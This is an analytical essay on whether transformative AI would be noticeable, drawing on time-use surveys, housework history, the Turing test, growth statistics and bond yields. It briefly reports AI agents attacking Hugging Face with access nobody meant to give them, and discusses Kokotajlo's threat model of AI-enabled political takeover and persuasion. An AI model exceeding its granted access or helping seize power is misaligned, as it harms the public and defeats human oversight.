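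Narayanan and Kapoor overstated their case when they wrote that a company's declaration of AGI would not be an "actionable event". At the time, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made it one. Microsoft's original rights covered OpenAI's models only up to AGI, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were due to end once it reached AGI. The two companies later reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In April 2026 they changed the deal so that the payments would continue through 2030 regardless of technological progress. When reporters asked Brockman about a formal declaration that September, he said the word no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

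These episodes are strong evidence against the idea that everyone would recognize AGI on sight. If Cowen was right, AGI arrived in spring 2025, nearly a year before Huang announced it and well over a year before Brockman did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* points out that Huang also called Astra AGI, so he has announced AGI on two occasions.

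But people would also give different dates if AI were crossing a broad, blurred boundary. People disagree about the age at which a child becomes an adult, even though children do become adults. Three announcements in eighteen months might mean that AI has met the lowest standards and that people with higher ones will follow, or it could equally mean that the incentives to make announcements have grown. We cannot tell which from the announcements alone. It would help to know whether people who had nothing to gain, and who had fixed their standards beforehand, were also changing their minds.

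### Effects that would not wait

The argument that AGI is no milestone relies heavily on slow diffusion. If a new system affects the world only after millions of people have learned to use it, no release date can matter very much. But some effects might not need millions of users. For example, an AI that improved AI would not need to spread beyond the company that built it.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, forecast that the leading laboratories would automate large parts of their research during that year. It predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them machines. Hospitals and law firms could carry on as before while this happened, and the systems the laboratories eventually released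 might be very different from those they started with.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents supports part of this reply. The agents acted without first being adopted by the public, and they used access that nobody had meant to give them. This counts against the claim that people decide how much power an AI has. But the attack did not transform the wider economy, and faster discoveries from automated laboratories might not transform it quickly either. Narayanan and Kapoor think the production of new findings is not the bottleneck in science.

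The 2025 essay gives reasons to doubt that AI could speed up its own development without limit, such as the cost of computing and the need for real-world data, but it concedes, "We could be wrong about this". If AI could do so, some effects might be sudden even while most of the economy adapted slowly. The essay adds that definitions of AGI would not capture this change, since a system might count as AGI without being able to improve itself, or the other way round.

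Their position has varied since then. In September 2025, replying to the writer Scott Alexander, they said that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better successors. They also argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the system. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that even self-improvement would follow the usual pattern of slow adoption. In July 2026 he told the audience in Seoul that his framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still thought that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work.

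The July wording is the most defensible, but it makes the view less useful for detecting a singularity. A framework that holds until a discontinuity cannot show that one has not begun. Axios reported in August that the industry had not yet achieved full self-improvement and that humans still chose the goals of research. People with access to the laboratories could check both claims now.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to agree that such checks are possible. The 2025 essay called for early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement, and they have been planning to turn their project for testing AI agents into a warning system for abilities that could have large effects. Their guide to their work, *At a glance*, still lists *AGI is not a milestone* among their foundational essays. It also lists an August 2026 essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies.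 The word "yet" leaves open when agents will be able to do such research, but the title is still a judgement of their abilities made at the time.

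## Whether daily routines reveal technological change

Everyone can observe their own routine, but few people can check whether AI research has sped up inside a laboratory. Someone who gets up at the same time, does the same job and cooks the same dinners as in 2020 may reasonably suspect that nothing very large has happened, though their routine is weak evidence if Sam Altman is right that a singularity would feel ordinary.

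People in this dispute often confuse what people do with what they notice. The English working year that Hans-Joachim Voth reconstructed lengthened too slowly to stand out in any one year. But a family notices running water the first day they have it, even if their housework still takes as long each week.

### Fifty hours of housework

Between 1920 and 1960, American households replaced wood and coal stoves with gas and electric ranges, scrubbing boards with washing machines, and buckets and wells with taps. Yet in her 1974 Scientific American article *Time Spent in Housework*, the sociologist Joann Vanek argued that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as women had about fifty years earlier.

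Vanek's evidence came from diaries. Under a 1925 law, the US government paid for studies in which more than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms, recorded what they did around the clock for a week. Vanek compared twelve of these studies with a national survey from 1965. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, the economist Valerie Ramey (2008) went back to the original studies. Except in two small samples, the average time spent on housework was between 47 and 56.5 hours a week.

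Women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent about as long on housework as women without them. A 1943 study of small towns in Mississippi compared 80 white housewives with 80 black housewives. Both groups averaged around 53 hours of housework a week, although most of the black families had no water supply in the house.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1985) argued that household appliances saved much effort but little time because they mainly replaced work that men, children and servants had done. The vacuum cleaner, for example, arrived just as servants were becoming scarcer. Their number fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households rose by a fifth (*Less Work For Mother?*, Invention & Technology). In richer homes the wife now did with a vacuum cleaner what a maid had done with a broom. Poorer families had never had a maid, but many later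 moved to bigger homes and began cleaning their rugs every week instead of beating them twice a year.

Laundry followed the same pattern. Families stopped paying laundresses and commercial laundries and changed their sheets and underwear more often. By the 1980s the average housewife washed roughly ten times the weight of laundry her mother had. The job took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Cars added a new task, because shops stopped delivering once their customers could drive. A time-use expert estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

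Economic theory never guaranteed that hours would fall. In Ramey's model, a household produces meals and clean clothes from machines, *K*, and its own hours of housework, *N*. If machines cost *q* to rent and an hour of paid work earns *w*, the household chooses

*K/N* = (*a* × *w/q*)^ε

where *a* is a constant and ε measures how easily machines can replace hours. Suppose that machines halve in price. If ε is 1, the household uses twice as much machinery for each hour of housework and divides its time exactly as before. If ε is above 1, it shifts time from housework to paid work. If ε is below 1, it shifts time the other way, because machines that need an operator are of little use without more of somebody's time. The same reasoning applies to an office. Cheaper AI could increase what people produce in a working day without making the day any shorter.

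Ramey also found why some economists had believed that housework had fallen steeply. Stanley Lebergott had estimated that housewives' weekly hours dropped by about 42 between 1900 and 1966. But he had misread one of his two sources, counting the work of servants and relatives as the housewife's own, and the other was a hypothetical example by the activist Charlotte Gilman. Ramey estimated that women aged 18 to 64 did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, while men did about seven hours more. When children and older people are included, housework per person rose by about two hours a week over the century. American labour productivity rose eightfold in the same period, according to NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*.

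Ramey's figures for the years before 1965 are estimates, because there were no nationally representative surveys. She used diaries from the 1920s to estimate how children and schooling affected a woman's hours, then applied the results to the population of each decade. This method assumes that appliances made no difference, so its results cannot prove that they made none. The best evidence for the assumption is that her estimate for 1960, 52.5 hours a week for married women without jobs, is very close to what the 1965 survey found.

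Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, dispute that hours stayed level. They analysed many of the original diaries, which researchers had recovered from the US National Archives, found two opposing trends, and claimed to refute Vanek. Ramey found that housewives in the 1960s spent less time on food and clothes than those in the 1920s, but more on shopping, travel, caring for people and managing the household. Whether hours stayed level therefore depends partly on whether activities such as driving to the supermarket count as housework.

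The answer also depends on the period studied. Gershuny and Harms covered 85 years, and housework hours fell a lot towards the end of that period. *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* reports that women's household work fell by 12.4 hours a week between 1965 and 2010. Electricity, running water and the main appliances mostly spread between 1900 and 1950, so if they caused the later fall, they took decades to do it. Women's move into paid work is at least as plausible a cause. Cowan thought that most of these women took jobs because they needed the money, and that the machines only made it possible to do both paid work and housework without ruining their health.

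### What the hours leave out

The hours people spend on daily tasks are a poor guide to how much the home changed. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon describes the American house of 1870 as cut off from the outside world. People carried in their water and fuel, and carried out their waste and ashes. Gordon cites a calculation from the 1880s that a typical North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying about 35 tons of water.

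By 1940 a well-equipped American city house was connected to electricity, gas, water, sewage and telephone lines. About four in five American homes had electric light and seven in ten had running water, though far fewer farmhouses had either. Gordon argues that well-equipped houses already had most of what makes a modern home comfortable. He counts this change among the greatest improvements in living standards in history and doubts that anything since has matched it.

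Ramey estimates that married women without jobs did 58 hours of housework a week in 1900 and 52.5 in 1960, about a tenth less. Almost everything they did in those hours changed, which the totals don't show. The women themselves could hardly have missed the change, since they no longer had to carry water.

Some of the largest improvements are hard to find in the diaries or in people's memories. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a mother might nurse a child with measles for a month, and pneumonia might require six months of bed rest. Invention & Technology suggests that nursing may once have been the most time-consuming part of housework. When a child never catches diphtheria, the family has no event to notice. If AI prevented accidents or found cures, much of the benefit would be hard to notice for the same reason.

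### The American day since ChatGPT

The American Time Use Survey offers a similar test for AI. Interviewers telephone people aged 15 and over and ask about everything they did the day before. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the survey for that year describes life almost entirely without it. The table compares the 2022 results, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2023), with the 2025 results, from its *American Time Use Survey* (2026). The figures are averages for the whole population and include weekends.

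| Activity | Minutes a day in 2022 | Minutes a day in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 541 | 542 |
| Paid work and related activities | 210 | 199 |
| Watching television | 167 | 157 |
| Household activities | 113 | 119 |
| Eating and drinking | 74 | 73 |
| Games and computer use for leisure | 34 | 37 |
| Socialising | 34 | 35 |
| Education | 26 | 26 |

Average time spent on each activity changed by no more than about eleven minutes a day between 2022 and 2025. Time in paid work fell because a slightly smaller share of the population worked on a given day, 41.5% instead of 43.7%. Those who did work spent 8.0 hours on it in both years. The smaller share could be due to an older population, or to chance, since interviewers spoke to only about 8,100 people in 2022 and 6,100 in 2025. A government shutdown also left the 2025 survey with no diaries for six weeks in the autumn.

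The time people spent on homework and research rose from nine minutes a day to twelve, even though students can hand homework to a chatbot. Only about one person in fifteen did any homework or research on a given day, so the rise may mean very little.

The clearest recent break in American routines came from the pandemic and had little to do with new inventions. The share of employed people who did some work at home on the days they worked rose from 24% in 2019 to 38% in 2021, then was 34% in 2022 and 35% in 2025. People already had the laptops and video calls they needed. Other changes have been slower. Average leisure time on games and computers rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025, but most of the rise had happened by 2022.

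AI use spread very quickly. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used the company's records to estimate that by July 2025 about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT each week and sending about 18 billion messages. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work.

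That comes to about 26 messages per user per week, or nearly four a day. If each takes two minutes to write and read, the average user spends between seven and eight minutes a day with ChatGPT. If a third of Americans used it this much, the average for the whole population would be about two and a half minutes, which is less than several of the differences in the table. Those minutes would also be spread across different categories, because the survey records only a person's main activity. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a report is recorded as working, and someone who asks it for a recipe while making dinner is recorded as cooking.

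A product can therefore reach a tenth of the world's adults in under three years and hardly change the results of a survey of how people spend their time. At least at this level of use, we can't tell from the survey whether the product has changed anything important. The survey also stops at the end of 2025, before the AI-written proofs and the attack on Hugging Face.

### How quickly unusual things become normal

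People might still notice a change that doesn't alter their daily routine, depending largely on what they compare the present with. Someone with a shifting baseline judges what is normal by recent experience and so doesn't notice gradual change. Some of the best measurements of this effect concern the weather.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore and colleagues studied more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States. They measured how often people in each county posted about the weather each week between 2014 and 2016. People posted more when the temperature was unusual for the place and time of year. Because some counties had recently warmed or cooled more than others, the researchers could estimate which past years people compared the weather with, which were roughly two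 to eight years earlier. People soon stopped remarking on unusual temperatures that recurred year after year.

Moore and colleagues also estimated the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures still made posts more negative after people had stopped mentioning the weather. People were still uncomfortable in weather they no longer found worth talking about.

People can miss a long trend if they compare the present only with recent years. Suppose a place warms by 0.03°C a year and its residents compare each year with the one five years before. The difference will always be 0.15°C, even after the total warming has reached three degrees. When the researchers combined their estimate of the baseline people use with climate projections, the differences people would perceive stayed close to zero for the rest of the century.

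Someone whose sense of normal came from the past five years might get used to AI abilities that doubled at a steady rate. But if each doubling took less time than the last, they would find each year stranger than the one before. A shifting baseline could hide a slow takeoff, but probably not one that lasted two years, because everyone's idea of normal would still include the world before it.

A slow trend can become easier to see if people look at the right measure. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Grace Liu and colleagues tested this with 799 people. Some participants saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures over the years, and others saw a graph of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both graphs reflected the same warming, but people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change about 0.4 standard deviations higher.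 At that difference, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

Modelling and further experiments with 398 people suggested that this was because the lake data created an illusion of a sudden shift, as if the town had moved from one climate to another. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 0°C, and that winters vary around their long-run average with a standard deviation of 2°C. When the long-run average is −3°C, the lake freezes in about 93% of winters. At 0°C it freezes in half of them, and at +3°C in about 7%. Steady warming would therefore take the lake from almost always freezing to almost never freezing within living memory.

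Neither study tested technology, and people should find it easier to notice that a new technology has arrived than that the climate has warmed. The weather varies so much from day to day that a slow trend is hard to feel, and nobody can return to the winter of 1995 to compare it with this one. New technology usually has a name and a launch date, people decide whether to pay for it, and they can compare a new phone with an old one that still works. Moore's result is more likely to apply once people have had a technology for a few years and no longer mention it. Even then, people who have stopped posting about something may still know that it has changed and say so in an opinion poll.

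Liu's result probably transfers better, because it concerns how people read a series of data on any subject. It suggests that people would see more change in a list of things AI could not do and now can than in a rising line of test scores. Such a list would help them notice a real transformation, but it could also make steady progress look like a sudden break, so it is a poor way to judge whether AI progress has sped up.

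### After the Turing test

For decades the Turing test was the most famous yes-or-no milestone in AI. In its original form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 such games with 126 students and 158 people from an online research panel. Interrogators used a split screen and had up to five minutes to question both.

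A machine that is indistinguishable from a person should win about half the time. The best one did better than that.

| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

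The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who used slang and knew about internet culture. ELIZA was included to check whether interrogators were guessing at random. If they had been, it would have won about half its games, so its low score shows that they could spot a poor imitation. In both groups of participants, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. LLaMa was less consistent, winning 45% of its games with the students and 65% with the online panel.

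When, or whether, a machine passed the Turing test depends on the version of the test and the standard for passing. Jones and Bergen reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) that GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games in a public online test, compared with 66% for real people. This version was easier for the machine because the interrogator spoke to only one party at a time. Someone could date the milestone to 2023 or 2025, or insist on a longer conversation and say that it has not happened yet.

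In a November 2025 post called *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote that people had talked about the Turing test as a milestone for decades, but when it went by, many at the company found it a little strange how much daily life carried on. OpenAI offered this as a lesson about AI in general, and it fits well with Altman's view that a singularity would feel manageable.

But life might have carried on because the ability matters a great deal and has not spread yet, or because it matters less than people expected when they made it a milestone. A five-minute chat tests very little of what most jobs require. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games, and they tended to judge by style and manner more than by knowledge or reasoning. The ordinary days that followed fit both explanations equally well, so they support OpenAI's lesson only for someone who already believes the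 test was important.

People also cannot be expected to notice a machine passing the Turing test, since anyone a chatbot fools online believes they talked to a person. Experience may no longer help much in spotting chatbots. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models were better at identifying them, but in the 2025 experiment, neither knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect.

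An unchanged routine can still rule out some kinds of technological change. Full-time employees in the United States worked an average of 8.1 hours on the days they worked in 2025, which would not have happened if AI had already replaced most paid work. The hard takeoff that Vernor Vinge feared can't have reached people who still commute to the same office. But an unchanged routine can't rule out a takeoff that has begun inside a few companies, or one that has changed what people produce in a day without changing how long they work.

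An ordinary week may be much weaker evidence against a takeoff having begun than against AI having already remade most people's work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a takeoff has begun. If they would have an ordinary week 90% of the time in a takeoff's first year and 98% of the time without a takeoff, then an ordinary week should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 48%. Now suppose they think there is an even chance that AI has already remade most people's work, and that they would have an ordinary week only 5% of the time if it had and 98% of the time if it had not. An ordinary week should then lower their estimate from 50% to about 5%.

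## Which measurements would reveal a transformation

People who judge the present by the past few years can miss a slow trend, but statistical offices keep the old figures, so measurements might reveal a transformation that people don't notice in daily life. The obvious measure is output, the total value of the goods and services an economy produces (GDP, for a single country). If AI changed the world as much as farming or industry did, output should eventually grow much faster than it does now.

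### How much growth would stand out

No economy grows at exactly the same rate every year, so an observer needs enough data to tell a lasting change from a lucky run. Suppose growth has long averaged 2% a year and varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average of *n* years then has a standard error of 2/√*n* points. If the observer wants a rise of *d* points to stand out by two standard errors, a common threshold, the number of years needed is

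*n* = (4/*d*)²

| New growth rate | Time for output to double | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 16 |
| 4% | 18 years | 4 |
| 6% | 12 years | 1 |
| 10% | 7 years | 1 |
| 30% | Under 3 years | 1 |

If growth rose from 2% to 3% and stayed there, after 16 years the economy would be about 17% larger than on its old path. Even then, the measured average growth rate would have only an even chance of passing the threshold, because random variation could push it either way. Growth of 10% would pass it in the first year about 98% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the early rise in British growth during the Industrial Revolution, about 0.3 percentage points, would have taken nearly 180 years to detect.

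Real observers would need to wait a little longer than the table suggests. Economies often grow very fast for a year after a slump, as many did after the pandemic, so a careful person would wait for a second year of data. Still, nobody with access to the figures could overlook 30% growth for long. Even an enormous change in growth may start small, though, which would make it harder to detect.

### A new mode inside the old economy

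In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to work out what such a start would look like by fitting curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Most of the early figures come from Brad DeLong, who inferred output from population by assuming that people long lived close to subsistence. Hanson found that a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes, fit the figures better than one smoothly accelerating curve.

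| Growth mode | Output doubles every | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. The date for industry is surprisingly late because the model allows for slow transitions. Farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming improved each other, so the farming mode faded gradually. The world was still in that second transition when Hanson wrote, and output was doubling about every 15 years.

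If the next mode sped growth up by a similar factor, output would double every one to three weeks. In Hanson's illustration, which uses 2041 as an arbitrary starting date, the growth rate that year would rise by 6% of its previous level, for example from 5% to 5.3%. Nobody could tell that from an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

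Output would therefore give only a few years' warning, but Hanson suggests that a new mode of growth should be visible earlier, as a small part of the old economy already growing at its own faster rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Hanson's candidate in 2000 was computer hardware, whose performance had doubled every one to two years for decades. This signal can be misleading because many things grow faster than the economy, and nearly all of them slow down once they become large.

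The forecast rests on very few transitions and very rough population estimates. Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much output would grow over the next century. Output grew by a factor of 37. The three-mode model predicted 22, and a model that added four exponentials together predicted 35. But the second model gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from under three weeks to four years. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

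### Four years before one

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Growth would average about 19% a year during the four-year doubling, compared with 100% during the one-year doubling. AI Impacts, a research group, set out to check whether history fits the general form of this pattern, in which any doubling in *n* years comes after a complete doubling in 4*n* years or less.

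By the standard of the earlier table, nobody could miss a takeoff that was slow in this sense. But AI could develop gradually without showing up in output that early. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. The AI part can grow very fast for years while still being too small to affect the total.

In a simple example from a reply to the post, AI does the same kinds of work as people, so its output adds to theirs, and AI output triples every year. Human output stays at 100 throughout the table.

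| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output very nearly doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. As the reply points out, this makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's definition. Growth first becomes noticeable in year 2, three years before output doubles in a single year. Anyone tracking AI output separately would have seen it tripling from the start.

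If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, total output could grow by about 1% in one year, 11% in the next and 100% in the year after that. It would double in a single year without first doubling over four years, and people would have only a year's warning from the statistics. The length of that warning would therefore depend mostly on how fast AI output grew while it was still small.

Yudkowsky thinks growth figures might give no warning. In a discussion of Christiano's definition, he wrote that he mainly expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". No growth figure could confirm or refute this in advance, so anyone who takes it seriously has to measure the AI systems directly.

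### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for a more sensitive measure than total output by asking what else would have to change if computers were about to take over the economy. He defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20% a year.

His model has two inputs. One is labour, which grows slowly, and the other is information capital, such as computers and software, which keeps improving. Output then grows at the rate

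*g*(*Y*) = *α*[*g*(*A*) + *g*(*K*)] + (1 − *α*)*g*(*L*)

where *g* means "growth rate of", *A* is the quality of information capital, *K* is its quantity and *L* is labour. The weight *α* measures how much output depends on capital.

How *α* changes depends on how easily computers can replace people. If replacement is hard, *α* shrinks towards zero, and slow growth in labour limits economic growth however good computers become. If replacement is easy, *α* rises towards one. Information capital then produces most of the output, and some of that output becomes more information capital, so growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation where technology improved by 10% a year and replacement was fairly easy, growth became extremely fast after about 70 years.

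Nordhaus derived several predictions from the model and compared them with American data up to about 2015.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Replacement neither clearly easy nor clearly hard | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
| Capital takes a larger share of income | Up by nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Passed |
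| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | It fell slowly | Failed |
| Information makes up more of all capital | A slow rise | Passed |
| Gains that official figures miss in computing appear in other industries | No broad sign of them | Failed |

Even the tests that passed did so barely. In the simulation, growth reached 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. At the recent rate of increase, the share would not reach 80% until about 2100. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

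Nordhaus's tests have an advantage over announcements by AI executives because he said in advance which observations would count for and against a singularity, and anyone can repeat the tests with newer data. He hoped they would provide a running tally of the evidence. He also believed that the displacement of workers would "flash warning signals" early enough for people to respond.

That confidence depends on his model being the right one. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the model's rate of innovation never changes. Growth accelerates only because the fast-improving part of the economy becomes a larger share of it. An intelligence explosion would instead speed up innovation itself, and could begin in a few laboratories without changing any of these national figures. The straight-line projection to 2100 is also doubtful, because capital grows faster and faster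 as the model approaches its singularity.

In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the version Nordhaus published in 2021, one commenter objected that he used a fairly small amount of short-term data and made strong assumptions about how technology would change. The commenter still accepted the results as real evidence against a singularity soon, and thought such economic arguments probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. That seems about right given what was known then. But Nordhaus's data end years before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether a takeoff began in the 2020s.

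### Why the effects can arrive late

Nordhaus also found that, across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, people tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on the things whose prices fell fastest. Rapid progress in one area therefore counts for less and less in total output, which limits how well output can be used to detect a transformation.

An extreme case shows how much this can hide. Suppose people always buy two goods in the same proportions and at first spend equally on each. If AI makes one good ten times cheaper, the same basket costs 55% as much as before, so people can afford about 1.8 times as many. If AI makes it 10,000 times cheaper, they can afford about 2.0 times as many. The good is a thousand times cheaper in the second case than in the first, but output is only about 10% higher.

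New technology can also take decades to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had been just as slow to raise productivity. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories.

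Many early adopters replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power round the building. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work required, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, so an observer in 1900 who looked only at productivity would have concluded that electricity hardly mattered.

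Measured productivity may fall before it rises when companies adopt a new general technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, argues that companies must first invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation, which statisticians mostly do not count as investment. If a company of 100 people moves ten of them from making products to redesigning the business around AI, its measured output falls by about a tenth, although the ten are building something valuable. When the new system starts to raise output, measured productivity rises suddenly without an apparent cause. On a graph, the dip and recovery look like a J.

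Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figure once they allowed for such investments in computers and software. The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because productivity has not jumped. But people could also use it to excuse any disappointing result, since useless spending on AI would produce the same dip, and only a later rise in productivity would show that the spending had been useful.

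### Losing control before getting rich

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, thinks people most need to know when they would lose most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI, which he calls the point of no return. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that economic output is a poor measure of this because the point of no return could easily come before growth picks up.

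Both events would result from AI's abilities after some delay, and Kokotajlo sees no reason for the delays to match. To speed up the world economy, people might have to design new products, build factories and make AI cheaper than human workers. A political or military takeover might require none of that. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run could never replace ordinary employees, but it could be worth the price to a political faction that wanted a brilliant adviser. Rival powers might also keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, or AI persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to control the technology.

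He grants that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. He claims only that the two need not coincide, which is hard to deny.

Kokotajlo's historical example is less secure. By 1700 European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend and did not take off until about 1850. A commenter replied that he was looking at the wrong figures. The UK's population had grown by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even 0.14% a year, kept up from 5000 BC to AD 1000, would have multiplied a population about 4,000 times, far more than any historian thinks happened. Somebody who watched the leading country instead of the whole world could have seen that something unusual was happening.

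Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. They nearly agreed on a modern equivalent, in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. He suggested that respectable economists might attribute the second doubling to recovery and noise until about its fifth year. If so, the statistics would have recorded the change all along, but people would have taken years to believe it.

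### What investors expect

Asset prices might give an earlier signal because they depend on what people expect. Kokotajlo thought the share prices of AI companies were a better guide than world output, though still not a great one. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed watching interest rates instead. They argued that people have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, and even less if they expect to be dead. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer them higher interest.

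A standard formula expresses this as

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* is impatience, *m* is the yearly risk of death and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. The last term, *γ*, measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1% and *γ* is 1. With expected growth of 2% and no risk of death, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone became certain of 30% growth, which is how Chow and colleagues define a transformation that goes well, it would be 31%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction with ordinary growth would make it 13%.

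Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices because good and bad outcomes push interest rates in the same direction. Share prices might rise at the prospect of rapid growth but fall at the prospect of extinction. Chow and colleagues also found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They call this evidence suggestive because it shows only a correlation and the overlapping periods are not independent of one another.

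In early 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. Interest rates reflect what investors believe about AI, and investors can be wrong. So a takeoff that surprised everybody would not affect bond prices until it was already happening.

Later research has made the signal harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around the dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. The latest version of the paper covers 30 release dates up to December 2025. Long-term yields *fell* around those dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

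Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the falls could be a coincidence. They compared the release dates with dates chosen at random within the same year, and with other events such as central bank meetings and government bond auctions. They also dropped up to three releases at a time to check whether the result depended on a few cases. They used Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

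Investors therefore seem to respond to AI, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues would expect if good news for AI meant faster growth or more danger. Under the standard model, investors' response implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if investors concluded from better AI that both abundance and catastrophe were less likely.

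Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that falling yields need not mean investors expect less growth. On their account, AI could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The gains from AI might also go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would raise demand for safe bonds. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone could download.

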